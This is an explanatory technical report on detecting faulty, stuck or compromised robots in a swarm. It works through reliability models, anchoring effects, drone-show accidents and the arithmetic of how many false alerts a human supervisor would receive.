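# Detecting faulty, stuck or compromised robots in a swarm and showing them to a human supervisor

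## Robot swarms, their supervisors and the ways a robot can go wrong

A robot swarm is a large group of robots whose collective behaviour arises from local sensing, communication and rules, without a central computer steering it. *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Millard, 2016) lists five conditions on which most researchers agree, though they word them differently. Each robot acts autonomously, senses and communicates only over a limited range, has a physical body, and would do the job badly or not at all on its own. The group must also be large, or at least follow rules that would still work if it were. One swarm, the Kilobots, had 1,024 coin-sized robots, each built with parts costing less than 15 dollars. Proposed uses for swarms include search and rescue, environmental monitoring and mine clearance.

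For example, one person might supervise a swarm of 100 drones searching a wooded valley for a missing hiker. Each drone has six rotors, a camera, a position sensor and a short-range radio. An hour into the search, four drones have problems. One has a dead motor, one is stuck in a tree, and one has a drifting position sensor, so its estimate of its own location gets slightly worse every minute. The fourth sends false reports because an attacker has altered its software. The other 96 are working normally.

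### Local rules and the person above them

A simple flocking rule can let drones move together with nobody steering. *Bugs with Features* (Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka, 2025) starts from a model in which each robot measures the distance r to every neighbour in range and compares it with a preferred distance d. Each neighbour contributes a force of K(r − d)/r², where K is a constant. A positive force pulls the robot towards that neighbour and a negative one pushes it away. The robot moves according to the sum of these forces. If d is 10 metres, a neighbour at 15 metres pulls with a force of 5K/225, and a neighbour at 5 metres pushes with a force of 5K/25, which is nine times as strong. In simulation, robots that start with random headings end up travelling in the same direction, though larger swarms take longer.

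That sum does not distinguish healthy neighbours from broken ones, so an immobile robot that the others still treat as working can hold back the whole swarm. This report calls the effect anchoring.

Information spreads by equally simple means. Khalastchi and Kalech (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems*, describe a search swarm in which the robot that finds the survivor lights an infrared beacon. Robots that can see the beacon transmit the number 1, and every other robot transmits the lowest number it receives, plus one. A robot or rescuer reaches the survivor by repeatedly moving to whichever neighbour has the lowest number. No robot needs a map, but a beacon lit in the wrong place can lead robots and rescuers away from the survivor.

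The supervisor oversees the swarm and steps in when needed. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examined this role in field exercises. In an Oregon State University news release, Adams explained that the commanders selected a "play", as a quarterback does, and made minor adjustments to it rather than driving individual vehicles. Supervisors can also use indirect methods, such as placing virtual markers in the environment or changing the spacing between robots, according to *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025). That study's tablet interface lets people mark areas for the robots to avoid.

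The supervisor usually sees a summary of how much ground the swarm has covered, how tightly it is grouped and whether it is moving in one direction. Summaries keep the work manageable, but they can hide a problem with a single drone. If 100 drones search equal areas, losing one cuts the rate of coverage by about one per cent, which is hard to spot on a constantly changing map. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that operators often still need access to individual robots to diagnose faults. They also expect software to do most of the monitoring, leaving the person to assign tasks and deal with novel problems. The software would then have to find the drone in trouble, and the display would have to draw the supervisor's attention to it.

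### What can be wrong with a robot

A fault is a defect in a robot's hardware or software that can make it behave wrongly. In a complete failure, the robot stops working altogether and affects the others only as an obstacle. In a partial failure, it loses some functions while others continue. The drone with the dead motor has failed partially because five rotors still turn and the radio still works. If its battery had died instead, the failure would have been complete.

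Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proactive–reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* that a partial failure is usually worse for the swarm than a complete one. Neighbouring drones stop including a silent drone on the ground in their calculations, but they still include one that can barely move if it keeps broadcasting.

A stuck robot cannot move as intended, either because it has a fault or because something around it is blocking it. The drone in the tree may have nothing wrong with it, but its trouble began at a clear moment, unlike that of the drone with the drifting sensor. O'Keeffe (2025) observes in *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms* that most earlier studies switched faults on suddenly in a few robots, whereas much real failure comes from gradual wear, such as dust building up on motors and sensors. When a robot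 declines gradually, somebody has to decide how much worse than new counts as faulty. Other faults come and go. Oğuz and colleagues give the example of satellite positioning that drops out among obstacles and then returns, leaving errors in the shared position estimates but no explicit sign of failure.

A compromised robot is one that an attacker controls or has altered. A Byzantine robot is any robot that sends wrong or inconsistent information, through malfunction or malice. The drone that sends false reports is both. The drifting drone, which nobody has attacked, becomes Byzantine once it broadcasts its wrong position. Neighbours may not be able to tell from a wrong message alone whether a malfunction or an attack caused it.

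Khalastchi and Kalech use their beacon example to show that some faults do more harm than others. A search swarm can tolerate one robot that cannot move, but a robot that lights its beacon by accident sends the others to a place where there is no survivor.

### Odd and faulty are different things

An outlier is a robot whose behaviour differs from that of most of the swarm, whether or not it has a fault. Many detection methods look for outliers because the designer then doesn't have to describe correct behaviour in advance. However, these methods can flag robots that have no fault and miss faulty robots that behave like the rest of the swarm.

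A healthy robot can look odd because few others do the same job. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) describes a search-and-rescue swarm that divides its robots among search, relay and response. Suppose two of the 100 drones hover over a ridge to pass radio messages between valleys. Their movement is more like that of the drone in the tree than that of the 90-odd drones sweeping the forest.

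Healthy robots can also behave abnormally by chance. *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017) reports 20 simulated runs in which 20 healthy robots formed a flock. In two runs, between one and five robots wandered for 40 to 120 seconds before they met the flock, which the rest had joined by 30 seconds. The detector flagged the late robots. They were behaving abnormally, as the paper says, but only because of where they had started.

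Conversely, a robot can be faulty without being an outlier if the fault has no visible effect. In the same study, a robot with a broken range-and-bearing sensor, which measures the distance and direction of neighbours, took part in a foraging task. The swarm identified it as faulty only about one per cent of the time. The robots hardly used that sensor while searching or returning to the nest, so the broken robot behaved like the others. It would not have stood out until the task required the sensor.

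A fault that most robots share is even harder to detect. O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* that the method of Tarapore and colleagues treats the majority's behaviour as normal and the minority's as a sign of faults. If a bad software update gave 70 of the 100 drones the same compass error, the 30 drones with correct compasses would be the outliers. More generally, O'Keeffe notes that methods that learn "normal" from the swarm itself cannot easily detect a fault affecting most of it, and that such faults can come from the environment as well as from the robots. Problems can also arise when every robot works properly. Khalastchi and Kalech describe a plan that leaves one robot idle and sends two others to the same patch, where they get in each other's way.

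### From detection to telling a person

Detection establishes that something has deviated from what it should be doing. Diagnosis finds the cause. Recovery removes the fault, isolates the robot or works around the loss. O'Keeffe adds that diagnosis also determines how urgently the remedy is needed, so it matters a good deal to the supervisor, who can act more easily on "Drone 41 has lost a motor and is holding its height" than on "Drone 41 is abnormal".

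*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) traces one motor fault from detection to the drone's new task. The design has no flight tests behind it, so the times are targets. A short circuit in one motor of a six-rotor drone cuts thrust by 40 per cent. Within 50 milliseconds, a separate safety monitor on board links the drone's unwanted turning to a spike in electrical current. By 100 milliseconds, the monitor has switched the flight controller to a four-rotor mode and limited the drone's speed. By 200 milliseconds, the drone has broadcast that its navigation and communication are normal but its propulsion is degraded. Within half a second, the neighbouring drones determine that it can no longer hold its search path, and they then spread out to cover the gap. The planning software applies an infinite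 penalty to giving the damaged drone any agile task but only a modest one to relay work, so the drone becomes a stationary radio relay.

That sequence happens too fast for a person to take part, but somebody still has to learn that the drone needs a new motor. The faulty drone now hovers in place as a relay and moves just like the healthy relays over the ridge, so a supervisor could not tell them apart on a display that showed only movement.

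The software can alert the supervisor before the end of the chain. It may need to do so because it cannot diagnose a drone's fault, or because the only remedy is for someone to reach the drone with a ladder.

### Who notices the fault

In self-detection, or endogenous detection, a robot finds its own fault, for example by comparing the motor speed it commanded with the speed it measured. In detection by neighbours, or exogenous detection, other robots observe the faulty one.

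A drone that has lost power cannot report the failure, because the computer that would run the check and the radio that would send the result are both off. Tarapore and colleagues make the same point about failures in the onboard computer. Other machines have to infer such failures from the robot's silence, so robots commonly send a signal, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. In the design by Giacomossi and colleagues, when a drone's heartbeat stops for too long, the other drones remove it from the roster and divide up its search area. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a similar "liveness check" for crashed control software in a fleet of 96 robots.

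A drone that goes silent may have crashed, but it may also be flying home normally with a broken radio. A heartbeat is also weak evidence that a robot is moving. Shefi and colleagues warn that a robot that keeps broadcasting while immobile may go undetected.

The drone in the tree could pass every check on its own parts while going nowhere, if the branches leave its rotors free, but its neighbours can see that it has not moved. Another option is to monitor each robot's progress on its task. Cline, Macaranas and Farzan (2026), in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, track how much of its task each robot has completed and look for progress that stalls or departs from prediction. Their method reacts late when communication drops out, because the progress reports stop arriving.

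Neighbours can also miss faults. In simulations by Tarapore and colleagues, healthy robots moved out of the way of a robot whose proximity sensors had failed. This prevented collisions, so the swarm often classed the faulty robot as normal. A self-check might have caught the fault. For the compromised drone, neighbours' observations are more useful than a self-check, because the attacker may control the software that would run it. O'Keeffe describes such a robot as "unable or unwilling" to identify its own faulty status. Its neighbours have to test its reports against what they can observe.

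### Right alerts, wrong alerts and the supervisor's question

An alert is a signal on the supervisor's display that a particular robot or group needs attention. Suppose the software raises five alerts in the search swarm. Three are for the drone with the dead motor, the drone in the tree and the compromised drone. The other two are for the healthy relays, and the drifting drone gets no alert.

The three correct alerts are hits, the drifting drone is a miss, and the two alerts on healthy relays are false positives. The false-positive rate is the share of tests on healthy robots that wrongly report a fault, here 2 out of 96, or about two per cent. Precision is the share of alerts that point to a faulty robot, here 3 out of 5. The supervisor sees only the alerts, and two in five of those are false, so a detector with a low false-positive rate can still waste the supervisor's time.

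This count includes the drone in the tree as a faulty robot, although all its parts work. A researcher who scores only hardware and software defects would mark the alert about it as a false positive, but the supervisor would still want that alert.

Reducing false positives generally slows detection. Tarapore and colleagues had their robots collect nine seconds of judgements before voting on a neighbour. Longer windows produced fewer false positives but slower detection. Which error is preferable depends on the consequences of each. Millard notes that a false positive can trigger an unnecessary recovery, while an undetected partial failure can let a robot go on harming the swarm.

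The four drones also differ in how urgently they need attention. The drone with the dead motor can probably wait for repair, provided it is stable and the others have taken over its area. A person needs to fetch the drone in the tree, but perhaps not before nightfall, so long as its neighbours have stopped treating it as a working member of the group. The drifting drone is more urgent than it looks, because it may be marking ground as searched that no camera has covered. The compromised drone could be drawing the whole search away from the hiker right now, even if it is flying perfectly. In this case, the two drones that are easiest to spot are the two that can wait, so the supervisor's display has to show which drones need a person and how soon, as well as marking whatever looks unusual.

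## Reliability models of swarms with faulty robots

Early papers on robot swarms often claimed that a swarm tolerates faults because its many other robots can carry on when one fails. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, objected that researchers made this claim much more often than they tested it, and that "robust" had at least five meanings. It could mean that the swarm has no central part to fail, that each robot is too simple to break often, that the swarm copes with noisy surroundings, that it can lose a few robots, or that it tolerates robots whose faults work against the rest. A swarm that copes well with losing robots may still be unable to cope with one that works against it.

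To find out which faults do that kind of harm, they studied a swarm that gathers around a beacon, as marine robots might one day surround an oil spill. The robots stay together by radio, each broadcasting its own identity and those of its neighbours. When a robot loses contact with a neighbour, it checks how many of its other neighbours can still hear the missing one. If no more than two or three can, it assumes it is leaving the swarm and turns round.

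Winfield and Nembrini considered six faults: dead motors, a dead radio, failed obstacle sensors, a failed beacon sensor, a control-system failure and a total failure. They checked each against the swarm's five tasks: staying together, keeping its network connected, moving towards the beacon, avoiding obstacles and surrounding the beacon. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, nine had a minor effect and six were serious. In all six, a robot with a working radio stood still or turned on the spot while the swarm was trying to move. A robot with a dead radio merely wandered off. Total failure was the least serious fault for the swarm, because a robot without power became one more obstacle.

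The count of six out of 30 may understate the risk because it gives every combination the same weight, while Winfield and Nembrini expected the motors to be the least reliable part of the robot. They also assumed that faults affect under five per cent of the swarm, and they ranked the effects mostly by reasoning rather than measurement.

### How many robots have to work

The crudest reliability model counts a swarm as working until its last robot fails. If each of ten robots independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of losing all ten is about one in ten trillion. Winfield and Nembrini rejected this model because their swarm's task was to surround an object, which one robot cannot do alone.

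In the k-out-of-N model, a swarm of N robots works if at least k of them work. If each robot works with probability p, independently of the others, the reliability R of the swarm is

R = Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = N.

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N, so each term is the probability that exactly i robots work.

Suppose the search for the missing hiker needs at least 90 of its 100 drones, and each drone has a 95 per cent chance of lasting the day. On average five drones fail, and the swarm can spare ten. The formula gives a reliability of 98.9 per cent. A swarm of ten drones that needs nine has the same proportion of spares, but its reliability is only 91 per cent, because losing two or more drones out of ten is more likely than losing eleven or more out of 100.

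The early claim therefore holds in this model only while each drone's reliability, p, is higher than the fraction of the swarm that has to work. If p falls to 90 per cent, the reliability of the large swarm falls to 58 per cent. If p falls to 85 per cent, the large swarm's reliability is about 10 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the ten-drone swarm.

The value of p may also depend on N. *Split over n resource sharing problem* (2026) compares one capable robot with many simpler ones, and its simulations include a failure rate that rises with group size, on the grounds that smaller robots break more easily. If a designer makes each robot cheaper in order to add more of them, a lower p could cancel out the reliability gained from the extra spares.

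The model also treats a failed robot as absent, which is still a common assumption in simulations. In *Split over n*, a failed robot stops and contributes nothing further. In the fault tests of *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, failed robots take no further part in the task. Such tests measure the work lost when a robot fails, but not any harm the robot does by continuing to signal.

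### How one robot anchors ten

Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured that harm on ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled laboratory robots. The swarm had to travel to an infrared beacon that no single robot could find. Each robot drives forward and turns away from any robot that comes too close. A robot that has gone 2.5 seconds without such a turn may be drifting away from the swarm, so it heads for the swarm's centre, which it estimates from the infrared light its neighbours emit.

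These rules keep the group together, and another rule moves it towards the beacon. A robot can tell whether the beacon is shining on it or another robot is blocking the light, but not where the beacon is. Robots in the light keep a slightly larger distance from their neighbours than robots in shadow. A lit robot at the front therefore moves away from a shaded robot behind it before the shaded one reacts, and many such moves shift the whole swarm forward. In the experiments, this required at least five robots.

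A robot whose motors have failed still emits infrared light. Its neighbours include it in their estimate of the group's centre, so when they turn back towards the group they also turn towards the broken robot. They get free only if their drift towards the beacon is stronger than this pull. A robot that has failed completely emits nothing, and the others go round it.

Bjerknes and Winfield ran each case ten times and timed how long the last of the moving robots took to get clear of the failed ones. They called this escape "self-repair", although Millard points out that the swarm leaves the failed robots behind without repairing them.

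| Failure, in a swarm of ten | Mean time to get clear | Runs in which the swarm got clear |
|---|---|---|
| One robot completely dead | 387 s | 10 of 10 |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s | 10 of 10 |
| One robot with dead motors, signals live | 879 s | 10 of 10 |
| Two robots with dead motors, signals live | 1,279 s | 6 of 10 |

At its normal speed, the swarm would have taken 328 seconds to move past a failed robot. One completely dead robot added about a minute to that, less than the ordinary variation between runs, while one robot with dead motors added about nine minutes. Even when the swarm escaped, it sometimes left a healthy robot circling the broken one, and with two broken robots it left as many as three healthy ones behind. The supervisor could then be missing more robots than had failed.

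### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

The paper then combines these times with the k-out-of-N model. Larger swarms of this kind are slower and wider, with speed proportional to 1/√N and diameter proportional to √N. A robot can fail anywhere in the swarm, so on average the swarm has to move half its diameter to get clear of it. Dividing that distance by the speed gives an escape time proportional to N. Ten robots took 879 seconds, so 100 robots would need 8,790 seconds, nearly two and a half hours.

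Bjerknes and Winfield used a mean time between failures of eight hours, taken from a two-year record of 13 mobile robots. At that rate, about 26 of the 100 robots would fail before the swarm escaped from the first failed robot. Bjerknes and Winfield set k, the number of robots that must keep working, at 90 per cent of the swarm size N, because the ten e-pucks always escaped from one robot with dead motors but not always from two. The model then gives the chance that no more than a tenth of the robots fail during one escape.

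That chance is about 0.9 for 20 robots, 0.5 for 40 and close to zero for 100. At about 35 robots, an individual robot's chance of lasting through the escape drops below 0.9, and adding more robots then makes things worse for the same reason as in the drone example. More reliable robots allow a larger swarm. With 24 hours between failures, which Millard reports from a later survey of mobile robots, the swarm can grow to 70 robots before its reliability falls to 0.9.

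The shape of this curve is better supported than its numbers. The escape time per robot and the 90 per cent threshold both come from ten robots in one arena, and the model extrapolates them to 100. It also treats every failure as the worst kind, although the eight-hour figure covers failures of all kinds. Bjerknes and Winfield concede that the true reliability at a given size could be higher or lower. They answer the objection that they generalise from one algorithm by arguing that a single counterexample refutes the claim that swarms are robust by default. That seems right, but it doesn't show how many other swarms behave like theirs. They expected the problem in tasks that robots must interact to complete, which they call team work, but not in tasks that each robot could do alone and the others only speed up.

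### Spare robots and robots that can stop the task

Suppose each robot has a one per cent chance of failing completely, and the swarm can still succeed after losing a tenth of its robots. A swarm of ten then has a 99.6 per cent chance of succeeding, and a swarm of 100 is practically certain to succeed.

Suppose instead that each robot has a one per cent chance of a partial failure that stops the whole task. The task goes ahead only if no robot has one, so adding robots makes the swarm less reliable, whereas in the first calculation they served as spares. The probability that the task goes ahead with N robots is 0.99ᴺ, which is about 90 per cent for ten robots and about 37 per cent for 100.

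Winfield and Nembrini combined both kinds of failure in one formula, R = (1 − a)ᴺ − bᴺ, where a is the chance that a robot anchors the swarm and b is the chance that it fails completely. The swarm works if no robot anchors it and at least one is still running. With a at 0.1 per cent and b at 10 per cent, the most reliable swarm has three or four robots, which they cautioned is too few for most swarm behaviour. The e-puck experiments show that one anchoring robot usually delays a swarm rather than stopping it, so the formula is a worst case.

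The same multiplication applies to any mission in which every step must succeed. *Robust Fleet Sizing for Multi-UAV Inspection Missions under Synchronized Replacement Demand* (2026) uses it for inspection drones that hand over to replacements. If each handover has a one per cent chance of finding no spare drone, a mission with 69 handovers is more likely to fail than succeed.

### Robots that discount slow neighbours

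If anchoring depends on robots treating a broken neighbour as a working one, they could learn not to. Shefi and colleagues tried this in simulation in December 2025, with robots that sensed their neighbours only through cameras. This is hard with a moving camera because a stuck neighbour seems to slide backwards as the observer drives past, while a healthy one travelling alongside seems to stand still.

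Their solution, which they took from marching locusts, is for each robot to stop now and then and watch. While it is paused, any movement it sees belongs to its neighbours. It marks a neighbour as faulty if that neighbour stays still the whole time it is in view during the pause. When the robot moves again, it ignores marked neighbours at a distance and steers away from those that are too close.

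Two healthy robots that pause at the same time will mark each other as faulty. When the simulated robots always avoided the neighbours they had marked, the swarm split into groups that went off in different directions. Halving the strength of their response to marked neighbours did not solve the problem. The solution was for each robot to choose at random, at every time step, whether to treat each marked neighbour as faulty or healthy, with equal probability. This limits the damage from a wrong mark, while still reducing a truly stuck robot's influence enough for the swarm to move on.

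Shefi and colleagues tested swarms of 25, 40 and 60 robots with none, 10 per cent or 20 per cent of them stuck, and ran each setting 50 times. They measured how closely the headings of the healthy robots agreed. Swarms that paused and watched did as well as ordinary ones or better, and the advantage grew with the number of stuck robots. With few faults the pausing swarm was slower than the ordinary one, because some of its robots are always standing still, but it kept its speed as faults increased, while the ordinary swarm slowed sharply. The method also helped when a fifth of the robots ran at 30 per cent of normal speed, after the researchers tuned the thresholds for that case. The simulated cameras had no pixel errors and always recognised a fully visible robot, so real robots would probably mark others wrongly more often.

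This makes a stuck robot much less urgent, but the supervisor still needs to know about it. In a swarm of 60 with 20 per cent stuck, 12 robots stay where they are while 48 move away in formation. The measure of order excludes the stuck robots, so it can be excellent even when a fifth of the swarm is missing. A supervisor who watched only the formation would have no reason to go back for them.

The marks would also make poor alerts as they stand. Being wrong about a neighbour for a few seconds does a robot little harm because it makes a random choice anyway, but a supervisor who received every mark would get many false alarms about robots that had merely paused together. Each robot also erases its marks at the start of the next pause, and it does not know its neighbours' identities or its own position on a map. The marks only help the swarm to steer. To turn them into a report that a particular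 robot needs collecting, the swarm would have to combine marks from several observers over several pauses and add an identity or a location.

### When one robot matters

Whether one failed robot matters depends partly on how much the others rely on it. *Swarm Performance Indicators* (Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert, 2023) offers two measures of how failures affect a swarm. P₀ is the performance of a healthy swarm of N robots, and P_F is its performance when m robots have failed. The robustness score is (P_F − P₀)/P₀ + m/N, which is positive if the swarm loses a smaller share of its performance than of its robots. The fault-tolerance score is (P_F − P_S)/P₀, where P_S is the performance of a healthy swarm without those m robots. If this score is negative, the swarm would do better with the failed robots removed.

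Milner and colleagues simulated 25 warehouse robots that delivered 39 items in 500 seconds when all were healthy. The robots had to deliver the items in the order requested, so a robot that picked up the next item and could not deliver it blocked all the others. One such robot did not reduce the output. Two cut it to 15 items, whereas a swarm of 23 healthy robots delivered 35. The robustness score was about −0.54 and the fault-tolerance score −0.51. The paper gives a single figure for each condition, and 22 healthy robots delivered one item more than 23 did, so small differences mean little, but the fall from 39 to 15 is far too large to dismiss. The robots did not have to move as a group, but the delivery order made them depend on one another, so a fault can spread even through a job in which every robot seems to work alone.

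Complete failures are generally less harmful than partial ones, as the e-pucks showed, but a partial failure is not harmful in itself. In the same warehouse, two robots that could not pick anything up left the output at 41 items, and so did two that could not communicate. Even two robots that constantly and falsely signalled that they were in the delivery area reduced it only to 38. A partly failed robot does harm when it keeps doing something that the others act on or wait for. The drone with the dead motor in the hiker search does little harm while each drone covers its own strip of forest, but it could hold the others in place if they were flocking.

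A swarm's spare capacity determines how many robots it can lose and still complete its mission. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) describes a group of five underwater vehicles, at least four of which must work. Each has a five per cent chance of failing over 72 hours, which gives the group a reliability of 97.7 per cent. If one vehicle fails at the start, the mission continues, but the chance that the other four all last is 81 per cent. The search swarm of 100 drones can lose one with hardly any change in its chance of success, but after ten losses it has no spares left. A supervisor may therefore find the number of spare drones more useful than an alert for every loss. In the warehouse, 100 robots delivered 74 items and 150 delivered only 69, so a crowded swarm might have robots to spare and even do better without them.

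Counting spares does not account for robots whose role no other robot currently fills. If the hiker search loses one of the two drones relaying messages over the ridge, it still has 99 drones and the reliability given by the k-out-of-N model barely changes, but the drones beyond the ridge may be out of contact. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* shows a partial remedy in simulated rescue, where the remaining robots redistributed searching, relaying and responding after some had failed. With such redistribution, the loss of a relay matters only until another drone takes its place, which requires that the others notice the loss and that one of them can get there.

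A healthy robot can hold back a swarm because of where it stands, and a display that shows only faults would not reveal this. Millard describes an e-puck run in which one robot's motors failed and two healthy robots broke away from the anchored swarm. The two then stood between the beacon and the other robots, partly shading them and weakening their drift towards the light. The others got free only after the two had moved aside.

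A faulty robot may need urgent attention because it endangers people or property, even if the swarm can complete its task without it. In December 2024, 500 drones took off for a light show in Orlando, Florida. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board, the crew had not sent the file with the final flight paths, and the show's position was seven degrees out. Drones collided and fell, and one struck a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. The pilot judged it safest to let the others continue, and they finished the show. About a tenth of the drones were lost or damaged, so the show would count as a success under a k-out-of-N model with a threshold a little below 90 per cent.

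Giacomossi and colleagues therefore calculate the risk of an uncontrolled crash separately from mission success. In their model, the crash rate is roughly the rate of flight-controller faults multiplied by the share of those faults that the safety monitor misses, plus the failure rate of the monitor's own hardware. They aim for fewer than one such crash in ten million flight hours. If flight controllers failed once in 10,000 hours, the monitor would have to catch more than 99.9 per cent of the faults, even if its own hardware never failed. Spare drones do not lower the crash rate, and 100 drones in the air accumulate 100 flight hours every hour.

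All the calculations above assume that robots fail independently, so they do not hold when failures share a cause. Suppose the only threat to the 100 search drones is a storm, which has a five per cent chance of bringing them all down during the day. Each drone still has a 95 per cent chance of lasting the day, but the swarm's reliability falls from 98.9 to 95 per cent, and adding spares cannot raise it. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) models a less extreme case. Its simulated drones at first fail independently, with a one per cent chance at each time step, but the risk then depends on where earlier drones failed, so the first loss is a warning about the drones nearby.

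Wind was the shared cause at a drone show in Melbourne in July 2023. The drones followed stored flight paths and could not sense one another, so they were not a swarm in the strict sense, but one pilot was in charge of all 500. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), 45 drones were out of position fifteen seconds after the first ones took off, and another 78 joined them over the next half minute. The wind had exceeded the drones' limit, and in the show area it was more than twice the limit. In total, 427 drones fell into the harbour. The control screen displayed the wind speed, but the pilot did not know that it did. The software had no wind alert, although a single warning about the wind would have been more useful than 123 separate drone errors.

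A response that is correct for one robot can cause problems when many robots make it at once. In May 2026, 89 of 1,000 show drones came down in Sydney, six of them on boardwalks and a bridge, Cove reported in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*. The operator told LBC that inaccurate positioning had led some drones to start failsafe landings. The ATSB lists no injuries and has not yet published its findings. A failsafe landing is sensible for one drone with a bad position fix, but a supervisor would want to know that dozens were about to land near a crowd.

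A swarm can recover from a fault that affects every robot if the fault is brief. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) describes simulations in which all 65 robots lost either their vision or their radio links for up to 30 seconds. The swarm reconnected and continued its mission in every trial, but in some trials it left up to three robots behind, and someone would still have to be told where to look for them.

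## How many alerts a swarm produces and a person can handle

Software has to tell the supervisor which robots have dropped out and where to look for them. To do that, it must check every robot repeatedly, and in a large swarm even rare false alarms add up.

Suppose a detector tests each of 500 robots once a minute, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. It wrongly reports each healthy robot about once every 17 hours, which would hardly trouble someone supervising a single robot. Across the swarm, it runs 30,000 tests an hour, which produce about 30 false alerts.

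If each robot develops a fault once in 100 hours on average, the swarm has five new faults an hour. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them, and raises one alert for each, gives 4.5 true alerts an hour. With the 30 false alerts, the supervisor receives 34.5 alerts an hour. Precision is therefore 4.5/34.5, or about 13 per cent, which means that roughly seven in every eight alerts are about a healthy robot. Precision is low even though the detector rarely makes a mistake on any one test, because the tests outnumber the new faults by 6,000 to one.

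### What raises and lowers precision

Let N be the number of robots, λ the number of faults per robot per hour, d the share of faults that the detector catches, r the number of tests per robot per hour and f the false-positive rate. Then

True alerts per hour = Nλd

False alerts per hour = Nrf

Precision = λd / (λd + rf)

In the second line, every test counts as a test of a healthy robot, which is close enough while few robots are faulty at once. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the example at a time.

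| Change to the example | True alerts per hour | False alerts per hour | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 30 | 13% |
| 100 robots instead of 500 | 0.9 | 6 | 13% |
| One fault per 1,000 robot-hours | 0.45 | 30 | 1.5% |
| One fault per 8 robot-hours | 56 | 30 | 65% |
| Stricter threshold: f = 0.01%, d = 70% | 3.5 | 3 | 54% |
| One test every ten minutes | 4.5 | 3 | 60% |

N cancels out of the formula, so a larger swarm has the same precision but more alerts. This makes small trials misleading, because with ten robots the same detector would give only one false alert every 100 minutes, too few for anyone to complain about.

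Precision falls as robots become more reliable, because real faults become rarer while false alerts continue at the same rate. Less reliable robots improve precision, but they also send the supervisor more alerts. At one fault per eight robot-hours, the rate that Bjerknes and Winfield used, even a detector with no false positives would send 56 alerts an hour.

Most detectors score how abnormal a robot looks and report the robot if its score exceeds a threshold. The stricter threshold in the table removes nine-tenths of the false alerts but raises the number of missed faults from 0.5 to 1.5 an hour. These two error rates are invented, and the trade-off between false alerts and missed faults varies with the detector and the fault. Testing less often also reduces false alerts, provided faults last long enough for the next test to find them, but a robot could then be faulty for ten minutes before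 it is tested.

### Waiting, voting and merging

The software can wait until a robot fails two tests in a row before alerting the supervisor. If errors are independent, a healthy robot fails both tests one time in a million, which cuts false alerts from 30 an hour to one every 33 hours. However, alerts about real faults arrive at least a minute later, and a robot with an intermittent fault may never fail two tests in a row.

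The two-test rule helps much less if errors repeat. If each false positive has an even chance of recurring a minute later, the rule still lets through 15 false alerts an hour. In the flocking simulations by Tarapore and colleagues, the healthy latecomers looked abnormal for up to two minutes. The two drones relaying messages over the ridge in the hiker search will look abnormal for as long as they hover. A longer wait between tests would prevent false alerts about the latecomers but not about the relays, for which the software has to take each drone's job into account.

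Another option is to require several neighbours to agree. Suppose five neighbours judge each robot and at least three must call it faulty. Even if each neighbour wrongly calls a healthy robot faulty one per cent of the time, ten times as often as the detector above, at least three will do so in the same test about once in 100,000 tests, provided their errors are independent. That is about one false alert every three hours for the whole swarm. If each neighbour recognises a faulty robot 80 per cent of the time, at least three of the five will recognise it 94 per cent of the time, so a vote can reduce both false alerts and missed faults.

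Voting uses radio messages and needs neighbours in range, so it can't check a drone caught in a tree after the others have moved on. Some of the voters may also be compromised. Even healthy neighbours are unlikely to make independent errors, since they are all watching the same robot in the same conditions. If one test in 1,000 is on a healthy robot that looks faulty to every neighbour in range, voting cannot bring the false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, and the supervisor again gets 30 false alerts an hour.

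Merging combines alerts that have the same cause. The figure of 4.5 true alerts an hour already assumes some merging, because a faulty robot that failed 27 of its next 30 tests would otherwise produce 27 alerts in half an hour. Process plants have the same problem with "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly. In *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, Dunn and Sands recommend making an alarm wait before it resets. A 60-second wait reduces a full cluster of chattering alarms to a single alarm.

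The larger gain comes from merging alerts across robots, for example into the wind warning that the Melbourne drone show lacked. However, if one of the drones out of position in a gust also has a dead motor, a single wind alert would hide that fault. Merging also can't combine 30 unrelated false alerts on 30 different robots.

### Alerting only when a person can prevent harm

Waiting, voting and merging help to establish that something is wrong. Whether to interrupt the supervisor depends also on what the supervisor could do about it. The software should send an alert when

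p × L > C

where p is the probability of a fault, L is the loss that a person could prevent by responding and C is the cost of the interruption, with L and C in the same units.

In the hiker search, the unit could be minutes of lost searching. Say an interruption uses up two minutes. The drone with the dead motor almost certainly has a fault, so p is 0.95, but its neighbours have taken over its strip of forest, and immediate action might save only one minute. The expected saving is 0.95 minutes, so the drone goes on a repair list. The software estimates only a five per cent chance that another drone is sending false reports, but those reports could misdirect the search for an hour. The expected saving is three minutes, so the supervisor gets an alert.

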